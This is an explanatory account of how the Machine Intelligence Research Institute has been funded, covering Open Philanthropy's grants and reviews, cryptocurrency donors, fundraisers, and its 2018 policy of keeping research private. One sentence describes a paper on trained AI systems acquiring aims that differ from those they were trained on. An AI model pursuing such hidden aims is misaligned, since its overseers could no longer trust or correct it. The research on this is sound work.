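# How MIRI Was Funded Before and After Its Turn from Research to Advocacy

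## MIRI's change of work and the people who have paid for it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a charity in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It sold that name and its annual conference at the end of 2012 and took its current name the next month. For much of its history it was known for alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Since 2023 it has worked mainly on advocacy, trying to persuade the public and governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

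MIRI depends on donations. Even *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has cost far more to produce and promote than it has earned, according to MIRI (2025). MIRI's advocacy therefore needs donors, as its research did. When MIRI turned to advocacy, it was still spending money that donors had given while it was a research institute.

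### Earlier changes of direction

The turn to advocacy was the latest of several changes in MIRI's work. MIRI recounted its history in January 2024, when it announced the new strategy. Its founders originally wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute took up the alignment problem, which it then called "Friendly AI".

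From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities, including the "rationality community", a network of people interested in better reasoning and in risks to human survival. In 2013 it made its focus agent foundations, theoretical work on what it means for an artificial agent to reason, decide and hold goals reliably. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to a set of alignment projects that needed more engineering.

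MIRI's fundraising appeal of December 2025 described all this as a single period, from 2000 to about 2022, with technical research as the main focus throughout. The longer account better reflects what donors were funding, since MIRI worked mainly on community-building in 2008 and mainly on research in 2018.

### The turn to advocacy

In December 2020 Soares, then MIRI's chief executive, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. According to a December 2024 status update from MIRI, it started to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while still supporting some research on a smaller scale, and began to move into communications and governance research in 2023. Malo Bourgon, by then Soares's successor as chief executive,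 announced the new strategy in January 2024 and said that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on.

MIRI had been shrinking its research programme for two years before its advocacy began, so the advocacy did not displace a thriving programme. Spending fell as the programme shrank, from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020 to a low of $5.4 million in 2022.

MIRI changed course because it judged that alignment research, its own and the whole field's, was going far too slowly to prevent disaster, and because an international halt had come to look more attainable. ChatGPT had set off a wide public discussion of AI, and policymakers and ordinary readers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, for instance when Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Still, Bourgon wrote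 that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to succeed and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. Harlan Stewart, who revived MIRI's newsletter in 2024 after a gap of well over a year, likewise wrote that MIRI had become more hopeful about intergovernmental agreements "(relatively speaking)".

One MIRI colleague disagreed with the change in a note attached to the January 2024 announcement. The dissenter accepted that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage. The dissenter wanted more empirical researchers and more technical work to support regulation, such as safety standards, and expected more from persuading AI laboratories and scientific advisers than from regulation within one to three years.

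The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in that month's newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic that such work would give significant results in the time available. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus or becoming its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and holds money for a group that runs its own affairs, as MIRI already did for AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI. Under fiscal sponsorship, donors could have kept funding agent foundations through MIRI with money set aside for it. MIRI decided that parting ways made the most sense, and the researchers carried on independently.

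MIRI still does what it describes as a small amount of alignment research in-house. The rest of the organisation now consists mainly of two teams. The communications team had about seven full-time members in December 2025, including Soares and Yudkowsky. The governance team does technical research on how states could design, monitor and enforce limits on AI development. It has published a draft international agreement for halting the race to superintelligence, and its members brief officials and legislators. During 2026 MIRI has also published policy memos and started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis.

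MIRI's projection for 2026 put $2.3 million out of about $8 million under "Research", a heading that now includes most of its governance work. The figure therefore covers different activities from the research spending of 2019, so donors can't compare the two directly.

### The terms on which donors give

The terms of a gift determine how a charity may use the money when its work changes. A charity can spend general support on any part of its mission, so it can move the money from mathematicians to press officers without asking the donor, as long as both serve that mission. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave MIRI about $2.1 million in general support in 2019.

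A restricted gift is one that the donor limits to a purpose or a period. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI about $15.6 million, of which it could spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million in 2025. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes restrictions only on when the money could be spent. The money for AI Impacts, by contrast, was restricted by purpose.

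For MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) promised a matching grant of up to $1.6 million, one dollar for each dollar that other donors gave. SFF mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

MIRI measures its reserves, the money it has in hand, in years of planned spending. It aims for at least two years, so a budget of $8 million for 2026 meant a target of $16 million. Large reserves let a charity change its work before it knows whether donors will fund the change.

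All of these gifts are tax-deductible for American donors because MIRI is a 501(c)(3) organisation under US law. This status also limits how much MIRI may lobby.

### The list of top contributors

MIRI publishes a running list of its larger donors. The version of 30 April 2026 shows six names with totals above $1 million.

| Contributor | Total on the list | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million | Grantmaker, mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money |
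| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4 million | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4 million | Grantmaking programme, mainly Tallinn's money |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.6 million | Co-founder of Skype, giving in his own name |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.6 million | Foundation of the investor Peter Thiel |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1.1 million | Charity that supports work on risks to human survival |

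MIRI's *Top Contributors* list includes only people and organisations that have given $5,000 or more and wish to be recognised, fewer than 200 of its 4,872 contributors. It omits the largest donor, the anonymous cryptocurrency investor who gave in 2021. Including an earlier gift of about $1 million in 2017, that donor has given about $16.6 million, more than Open Philanthropy. The list also omits Brian and Sabine Atkins, whose money started the institute.

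Moskovitz is also missing from the list. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that he gave $10 million in early 2026, which would put him above every individual in the table. MIRI's account suggests that the money came within weeks of January, well before the list's April update. MIRI gives no reason for the omission.

MIRI's amounts for each donor include "matching funds leveraged", so a person who gave $10,000 during a one-for-one match may appear with $20,000. If the matching funder's line includes the same $10,000, adding up the amounts counts it twice. Something like this might explain why MIRI's total for Open Philanthropy is about $1.2 million higher than the $14.7 million that the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry gives for the period up to July 2022, though later payments could also explain it.

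Nor does the list give a clear picture of who is paying now. MIRI divides it into "recent" and "past" contributors and counts as recent anyone from whom at least $500 came in the last five years. Open Philanthropy stands at the head of the recent group, described there as "active supporters", but the last instalment of an old grant would be enough to keep it there. (The name is old as well: the organisation is now Coefficient Giving, as *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement from another AI safety group, records.)

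Institutions and individuals are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Tallinn's personal gifts and the SFF's total $5.0 million, most of it from Tallinn's own fortune, though part passed through a committee of advisers. Open Philanthropy has professional staff who investigate grants, but its money comes mainly from one couple. The shift from institutions to individuals that people describe in MIRI's funding is mostly a change in who makes the decision, since the money often has the same owner.

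### The first donors

Individuals funded MIRI long before any large institution did. The Atkinses funded its start in 2000. Peter Thiel, who had made his first fortune with the payments company PayPal, began funding it in 2005, according to a passage from Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. In 2006 Thiel, the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI first held at Stanford University.

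Much of the surviving record of Thiel's giving concerns matching donations. In 2007 the institute announced a $400,000 matching challenge to pay for that year's expansion. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* names Thiel as the funder, but the institute's own announcement thanked "matching fund donors" in the plural, so others may have contributed too. In December 2010 Thiel invited wealthy people in Silicon Valley to hear from eight unconventional organisations, including the Singularity Institute. His foundation offered to match what each guest gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* offers a guess that about 200 people attended. If so, the institute could have received at most $200,000 in matching funds from the event.

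The Thiel Foundation, which gave $1,627,000 in total, is now first on MIRI's list of past contributors. The list does not date the last gift, but Thiel has described how his sympathy ended. In remarks transcribed by the blog New Savanna (2023), he recalled the institute promoting fast, utopian technological progress and said that by 2015 it seemed to him to have shifted "from transhumanism to Luddite", from wanting to improve humanity through technology to wanting to slow technology down. His recollection does not fit MIRI's chronology well. By MIRI's account, the institute had stopped trying to speed up AI around 2003, two years before his first gift, and in 2015 it mainly did mathematical research and was not campaigning for a halt. Perhaps the Summits, which Kurzweil co-founded, had given him a more optimistic idea of the institute than its staff held.

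MIRI had therefore lost the goodwill of Thiel, one of its largest early backers, about eight years before it turned to advocacy, and the advocacy has not won him back. In a lecture on 15 September 2025, the day before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, Thiel said that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

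## Open Philanthropy's grants, 2016 to 2020

Open Philanthropy made four general support grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, totaling $14.6 million. The two sides had been debating in public since 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, who was Open Philanthropy's executive director in 2016, published a critique of MIRI. Exchanges on strategy and existential risk followed in 2013 and 2014. Open Philanthropy wrote that its conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate the risks of advanced AI.

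| Award | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff decision after a review of MIRI's research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Staff decision, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes, with an addition in November 2019 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |

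### The 2016 assessment

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to judge. MIRI was outside academia and its problems often fell between established subfields, so few people were clearly qualified to assess its papers. Open Philanthropy therefore organised its own review. It asked MIRI for noteworthy recent work and received five papers and results from the previous 18 months, all in agent foundations. MIRI favoured work by newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what one more hire would be likely to contribute.

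Four of the five dealt with "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. An example is judging how likely it is that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7 before calculating it. The other dealt with how a computer system could reason reliably about computations similar to its own.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written pieces. The advisers were Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the remaining result, called logical induction, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Christiano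 and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

The reviewers mostly thought the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in proof-checking software. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy judged the reviewed work as a whole comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research it might fund. It held the second conclusion tentatively, since some advisers thought versions of the research could be quite valuable if pursued effectively.

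The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Their objection looks stronger now that deep learning underlies all the leading AI systems. MIRI's leaders had reached a similar view by 2024, when they parted with the agent foundations team.

MIRI (2016), announcing the grant that September, described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as mostly reasonable. It had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence of poor research. Open Philanthropy knew of the prediction but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and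 other researchers.

MIRI also argued that two of the papers reviewers had thought unimportant were important, because they had led directly to logical induction. It wrote that if the reviewers couldn't see that these were steps in the right direction, perhaps MIRI had explained them badly, or perhaps nobody could have judged their importance from the papers alone. MIRI was still writing up logical induction, so most outsiders could not yet check the argument.

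### Why Open Philanthropy gave anyway

Open Philanthropy gave the $500,000 despite its "strong reservations" about the research, partly because it did not fully trust its own judgment. MIRI had worked on the dangers of AI for many years when few others did, and Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about its work. If the research was better than it looked, supporting it could be very valuable, especially since conventional funders were unlikely to do so.

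Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's work outside its technical research. MIRI had written in depth about the value alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few people were paying attention to it, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. MIRI had also given substantial early help to the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, both of which Open Philanthropy later funded. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to bring more technical people into the field. It also saw MIRI's unusual pessimism as an advantage, because it thought some researchers should concentrate on how the standard approaches could go wrong.

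Part of the money was compensation for the great deal of time MIRI's senior staff had put into the review. Open Philanthropy thought this warranted a "participation grant", though not one as large as $500,000.

The first grant was partly a reward for MIRI's early public writing. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest institutional funder, nevertheless thought that MIRI's communication had often done harm. It complained of "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways" of communicating and of some unprofessional behaviour by staff. It believed that MIRI had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI, and it saw potential for more such harm. It had these doubts seven years before public communication became a main part of MIRI's work.

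Open Philanthropy could see a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The top figure would have allowed MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers and stop prioritizing fundraising. Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget of roughly $2 million, to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it strongly enough to meet all its needs. It was still the largest grant MIRI had ever received.

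Open Philanthropy wrote that there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, but it planned a deeper reassessment after two years. It would probably need a clearer case for MIRI's existing research, impressive results from its newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit to continue funding MIRI beyond that point.

### The larger grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy increased its funding sooner than it had planned. In October 2017 it committed $3.75 million over three years. This was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the annual rate of its first grant.

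Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from an unnamed machine learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and very highly regarded in the machine learning community, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated the reviewer outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work.

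The other reason was that by 2017 Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would stand out less. In 2016 it had made few, and it worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

Open Philanthropy said that it would not generally make a comparable grant to a laboratory because of a single favourable review. It added this review to its earlier case for MIRI, which was based on MIRI's thoughtfulness, shared values, distinctive views and history in the field. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research, but it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

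Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical work on AI safety, published a fuller account of the doubts that year in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*. Highly reliable agent design was MIRI's name for the part of agent foundations that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. It aimed at a complete and principled theory of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Dewey reconstructed MIRI's case for it as follows:

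1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and many plausible systems will eventually be too capable for people to intervene.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. The designers therefore need the theory first.

Dewey agreed with much of this. He thought the existing theories were unsatisfying and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. His main doubt was whether the kind of theory MIRI wanted would apply to real machines. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. He reasoned that if the approach were promising for advanced systems, some early results ought to be useful for current ones.

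Dewey also took the lack of enthusiasm among AI researchers as evidence against the work. MIRI's style and its distance from academia could explain some of this. For example, he believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. But he knew a few philosophers who had studied that work seriously and thought well of it, and he knew of no similar support for the AI research. AI researchers had also responded well to other topics MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to accept correction), which suggested that they were willing to listen to MIRI when they found its ideas useful.

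Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that MIRI's theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, assuming that the theory matured and that others did relatively little alignment research. He was more hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, and he thought MIRI's theory would add little if that worked. Accounting for such alternatives lowered his estimate to around 10%, which he considered the relevant figure for a funding decision.

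An estimate of 10% is compatible with the grant. Open Philanthropy called its approach "hits-based" giving, in which a few large successes are expected to make up for many failures, and a one in ten chance of substantially helping to prevent a catastrophe could easily justify $1.25 million a year. But donors would have been wrong to take the 2017 grant as a sign that MIRI's research had won Open Philanthropy over.

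A smaller grant of $150,000 followed in June 2018, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018), published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to spend the money on stipends and guidance for programmers and other technical people who wanted to leave their jobs and move into AI safety, typically over three to six months.

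### A committee's averages, 2019 and 2020

For its last two general support grants to MIRI, Open Philanthropy no longer relied on one programme officer to recommend an amount. It explained the new method in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, a page last updated in September 2019. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time, and Open Philanthropy regarded MIRI as part of it.

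The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. Its members read material from the candidate organisations and met to discuss them, including how much more money each could use. Each member then divided a set budget among the organisations and could save some of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the members' figures to set the size of each grant. For example, if two members of a three-member committee allotted an organisation $2 million and the third allotted it $5 million, it would receive $3 million.

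Averaging gives weight to enthusiastic members. Under majority voting, the organisation in this example would have received $2 million. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to preserve room for individual judgement, which suits an organisation like MIRI that a few people rate very highly and many do not. The drawback is that nobody can give a single reason for the final figure, because the members may have had different reasons.

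The committee's first grant to MIRI, in February 2019, was for about $2.1 million. Open Philanthropy increased it to $2,652,500 over two years that November. This was in addition to the three-year grant from 2017. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists MIRI's planned activities as alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships.

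In February 2020 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $7,703,750 over two years. Its explanation was a few sentences long and said almost nothing new about MIRI. As in 2019, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before and that the amount came from averaging the committee's judgments. The grant was about 15 times as large as an earlier $500,000 grant, which Open Philanthropy had explained in thousands of words.

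Open Philanthropy said it had adopted the committee partly because it struggled to understand each organisation well enough to provide the oversight that its large share of the funding called for. It also said that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations had been deeper than they were. It described the process as an experiment, and donors were relying on that process if they gave to MIRI in 2020 because Open Philanthropy had just made a very large grant.

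### How much MIRI depended on the grants

When MIRI announced the 2020 grant, it included about $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant. This brought the total to about $8.76 million for 2020 and 2021, or $4.38 million a year. MIRI said this was roughly 60% of its predicted budgets, which implies that it expected to spend about $7.3 million a year.

Open Philanthropy had paid for about a quarter of MIRI's budget in 2016 and had aimed for about half in 2017. The budget had since more than tripled, so the annual amount from Open Philanthropy was almost nine times what it had been in 2016. Yet Open Philanthropy had originally kept its grant small to avoid signaling too strong an endorsement, and its published view of MIRI's research had improved only modestly since.

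MIRI wrote that the new money put it in an "unexpectedly good position" to expand its research team. Later that year, Soares said that the main research effort had largely failed. Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI covered the two years in which MIRI began to scale back its research. The grant was for general support, so it did not require MIRI to continue the programme.

### The money that did not come from Ben Delo

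When MIRI announced the 2020 grant, it mistakenly attributed about $6.24 million to Open Philanthropy's main funders and the other $1.46 million to a partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI repeated this attribution in its newsletter, and the error still causes confusion.

MIRI had good reason to believe this at the time. Karnofsky (2019) had announced in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Delo would initially provide about $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to distribute to causes concerned with the long-term future. Open Philanthropy then told a few grantees that the partnership was paying for part of their grants. Open Philanthropy abandoned the plan after learning of legal charges against Delo and, according to an update to Karnofsky's post, never received any money from him. Moskovitz and Tuna paid for all the grants in question.

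MIRI has corrected both the announcement and the newsletter, but it identifies the source of the money only as "other funders". Good Ventures' entry for the grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*, still lists $6,243,750, exactly $1.46 million less than MIRI received. Perhaps Good Ventures never updated the entry, or Moskovitz and Tuna paid the remainder another way. In either case, the whole 2020 grant was the couple's money, and Delo does not belong among MIRI's cryptocurrency donors.

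### Reconciling the totals

The four general support grants add up to $14,606,250, but MIRI credits Open Philanthropy with $15,925,143 on its April 2026 list. Nearly all of the difference is money for AI Impacts, for which MIRI acted as fiscal sponsor. AI Impacts asks donors to make their cheques out to MIRI and write "For AI Impacts" on them.

AI Impacts received $32,000 in general support from Open Philanthropy (2016). Open Philanthropy gave it another $100,000 in 2018 and $50,000 in 2020, both times explicitly "via" MIRI. It then made two larger grants, one of $364,893 in June 2022, recorded in *AI Impacts — General Support* (2022), and another in 2023 of $620,000 over two years.

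| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Four general support grants to MIRI | $14,606,250 |
| Retraining grant, 2018 | $150,000 |
| Five general support grants to AI Impacts | $1,166,893 |
| Sum | $15,923,143 |
| Open Philanthropy's total on MIRI's list | $15,925,143 |

The sum falls only $2,000 short. The list as it stood in October 2025 supports this explanation. MIRI then gave Open Philanthropy's total as $14,758,050, within $1,800 of the general support and retraining grants alone, and apparently began including the AI Impacts money after that. The explanation is still an inference from these close matches, and it requires leaving out a further $345,000 that Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts for a survey of experts. Neither organisation has explained how it handled that grant.

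About $14.8 million of the total was for MIRI's own work, and the rest was for AI Impacts, a project that MIRI housed. The two largest AI Impacts grants were made within the last five years, which helps explain why MIRI still counts Open Philanthropy among its recent supporters.

### After 2020

Open Philanthropy's published grants include none for MIRI's own work after February 2020. MIRI's list matches this, because the known grants account for all but $2,000 of its total. The last grant covered two years, so by MIRI's budgeting the general support lasted until the end of 2021.

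Neither Open Philanthropy nor MIRI appears to have published a reason why the funding ended, or said whether MIRI asked for a renewal. MIRI did not explain it in 2026 either, when it announced Moskovitz's personal gift. Open Philanthropy dissolved the committee in February 2022, around the time a renewal would have been due, and gave its work to two Open Philanthropy teams, but it has not linked this change to MIRI.

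MIRI's advocacy can't have caused the lapse in funding, because it began in 2023, after the last grant had ended, but it may have affected whether Open Philanthropy considered giving again. Open Philanthropy's 2016 criticisms of MIRI's research and public manner don't explain the lapse by themselves either. Open Philanthropy made them before it gave MIRI another $14.1 million in general support, and it continued to fund alignment research elsewhere after its grants to MIRI stopped.

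## Public fundraisers and cryptocurrency gifts, 2015 to 2021

Individual donors supported MIRI throughout the years it received grants from Open Philanthropy. Many gave during public fundraisers, for which MIRI set targets, explained how it would use the money and published the results. A few gave far larger sums in cryptocurrency, sometimes outside a fundraiser. The table shows one fundraiser for each year from 2015 to 2019.

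| Fundraiser | Targets | Raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | Five, from $250,000 to $6 million | $631,957 | 263 |
| 2016 | About $750,000 | $589,248 | 251 |
| December 2017 | $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | 358 |
| November and December 2018 | $500,000 and $1.2 million | $951,817 | 348 |
| December 2019 | $1 million | $601,120 | 259 |

The totals are fairly similar except in 2017. MIRI raised slightly less in 2019 than in 2015, although its annual spending had more than tripled since 2016.

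### Targets tied to hiring

In 2015 MIRI had three researchers, with two more about to start. Soares (2015) announced that summer's fundraiser, set five targets, and explained what MIRI could do at each. With $250,000 it could continue all its current work and add one to three researchers. With $500,000 it could grow to ten core researchers within a year, and with $1.5 million it could recruit leading mathematicians from around the world. At $3 million it would add conferences and reserves that would last longer, and at $6 million it would build a second research team to try a different approach to alignment.

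Donors gave enough to pass the second target but less than half of the third. The fundraiser was still the largest MIRI had run. MIRI had no matching offer that year because the large donors who would normally have matched other people's gifts gave directly.

The 2016 fundraiser fell about $160,000 short of its target, and later donors made up the difference in November and December.

In these years donors could see roughly what additional donations would buy. The money would pay for more researchers, and MIRI published most of their work.

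### The boom of 2017

In May 2017 an anonymous investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum platform. MIRI announced in its newsletter that this was its largest donation so far. That October, Open Philanthropy made a larger payment of $1.25 million, the first under its three-year grant.

MIRI based its targets for the December fundraiser on how fast it might grow. The lowest, $625,000, would pay for its planned 2018 hiring but probably not for further growth in 2019. At $850,000 it could roughly double its research staff over two years, and at $1.25 million it could hire faster and still keep a year and a half of reserves. MIRI was already so much better funded than before that it told long-time supporters this might be a good year to consider other projects, though it didn't know of any that it thought were a better use of their money.

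The fundraiser brought in twice its highest target. According to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), 66% of the total came in cryptocurrency, which is about $1.65 million. Vitalik Buterin gave ether worth $763,970 near the end of the month. Two bitcoin investors, Christian Calderon and Marius van Voorden, gave $367,575 and $59,251. Three professional poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, also gave cryptocurrency, matching other people's donations up to $300,000. Donors reached that limit within two weeks.

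These gifts and the match supplied about 90% of the cryptocurrency and about 60% of all the money raised in the fundraiser. About 240 of the 358 donors gave less than $500 each. Subtracting the larger gifts that MIRI listed leaves at most about $169,000 from these donors, under 7% of the total.

MIRI had its best fundraising year to date in 2017. Its *2017 in review* (2018) credits both Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency holders, who had responded to the boom "with a great deal of generosity". Open Philanthropy's grant and individual donations therefore grew together.

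MIRI used much of the windfall to grow faster. It spent about $3.5 million in 2018, according to its next appeal (MIRI, 2018), a level it had expected a year earlier to reach only in 2019. It ran eight free workshops for computer scientists, expanded its internships, looked for better offices and offered higher pay to senior recruits. It also raised the salaries of some staff who had earlier asked for low pay to keep its costs down.

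Most of these costs were ongoing, but a few people had funded them with gifts made while cryptocurrency prices were rising. MIRI therefore had to keep raising money at the new level or find another source.

MIRI aimed to raise enough each year to pay for the next. In 2018, it expected to spend about $4.8 million the following year, or $5.5 million if hiring went very well. It had raised about $4.3 million by late November, so it set fundraiser targets of $500,000 and $1.2 million. It raised $951,817, comfortably above the first target, but its spending in 2019 came to about $6 million, more than its higher estimate.

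### Research that donors could not see

A few days before the 2018 fundraiser opened, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Researchers would share results only inside the organization unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety.

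The policy applied above all to the programme MIRI had begun in 2017. Soares described the programme's general aims but said MIRI would not distribute the technical details any time soon. One aim was to find new foundations for machine learning, designed from the start so that people could understand and align the resulting systems. MIRI was building software to test its ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

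One of his reasons was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares said MIRI's discoveries might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower limits in place of single numbers so that the user knows how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy without making them faster, and he thought MIRI should publish discoveries like that as widely as possible. But they might instead resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of the methods that can. Discoveries of that kind might speed up dangerous AI, and Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind MIRI would make.

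Another reason, Soares wrote, was that some of the researchers, himself included, flinched from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered. The researchers reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Soares also thought that writing up half-formed ideas took a lot of time and helped few people outside MIRI.

Soares acknowledged that the worry about speeding up AI mattered less if existing deep learning methods were already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence how others built it. Deep learning has since advanced so quickly that this part of the case looks weaker than it did in 2018. The claim that privacy helped people think is harder to assess because the evidence for it was the researchers' own reports.

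Soares expected the policy to cost MIRI money. With less of the work visible, he wrote, prospective donors would find it harder to judge whether MIRI deserved their support. Costs like this had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. It now seemed workable partly because the gifts of 2017 had helped make funding less of a constraint.

In the same post, Soares stressed that MIRI's aim was research and that outreach was not its comparative advantage. He thought other organisations were already doing plenty of persuasion and field-building. Donors who read the post before giving to the 2018 fundraiser would have expected to fund private technical work. After 2023, MIRI's priorities were nearly the reverse, with advocacy ahead of research.

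### What the secrecy asked of donors

Donors now had to trust that MIRI's hidden research was valuable and that MIRI had good reasons for hiding it. Donors who relied on outside advice found that the adviser had the same difficulty. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), from the popular blog Slate Star Codex, sent readers interested in AI safety to an annual review of the field by a pseudonymous writer called Larks. Larks had given to MIRI for many years and admired its earlier work, but decided at the end of 2018 not to give again because of the lack of disclosure. Larks also counted MIRI's large budget and reserves against it.

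The reviewer saw a dilemma in funding private work. Refusing to fund it would give researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas, but funding it on trust would make it easy for charlatans to get money. A charity that published nothing might have important secrets, nothing worth publishing, or staff who simply enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. The reviewer thought MIRI's researchers probably believed their work was important, but pointed out that talented groups had spent years in isolation on pointless projects before.

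A few large donors could have read the private research and told everyone else whether it was worth supporting, but the reviewer knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. The reviewer's opinion had not changed much a year later.

MIRI still discussed some of its research publicly. When MIRI (2019) asked for donations that December, it pointed to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how a trained AI system might acquire aims that differ from those it was trained on. But MIRI warned that the work it could describe was not necessarily representative of all its research.

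Donors had mainly Soares's impression of how the new programme was going. He reported that progress in 2019 had been steady but slower than he expected, and that he felt less confused each week. To illustrate the kind of progress he meant, he described discovering that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results yet but expected some reasonably soon.

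A donor could do little with this report except decide how far to trust Soares. The reviewer gave little weight to his admission of slow progress, reasoning that such statements mostly show how optimistic an organisation is or how eager it is to sell itself. But the admission turned out to be a useful warning, as Soares concluded a year later that the programme had largely failed.

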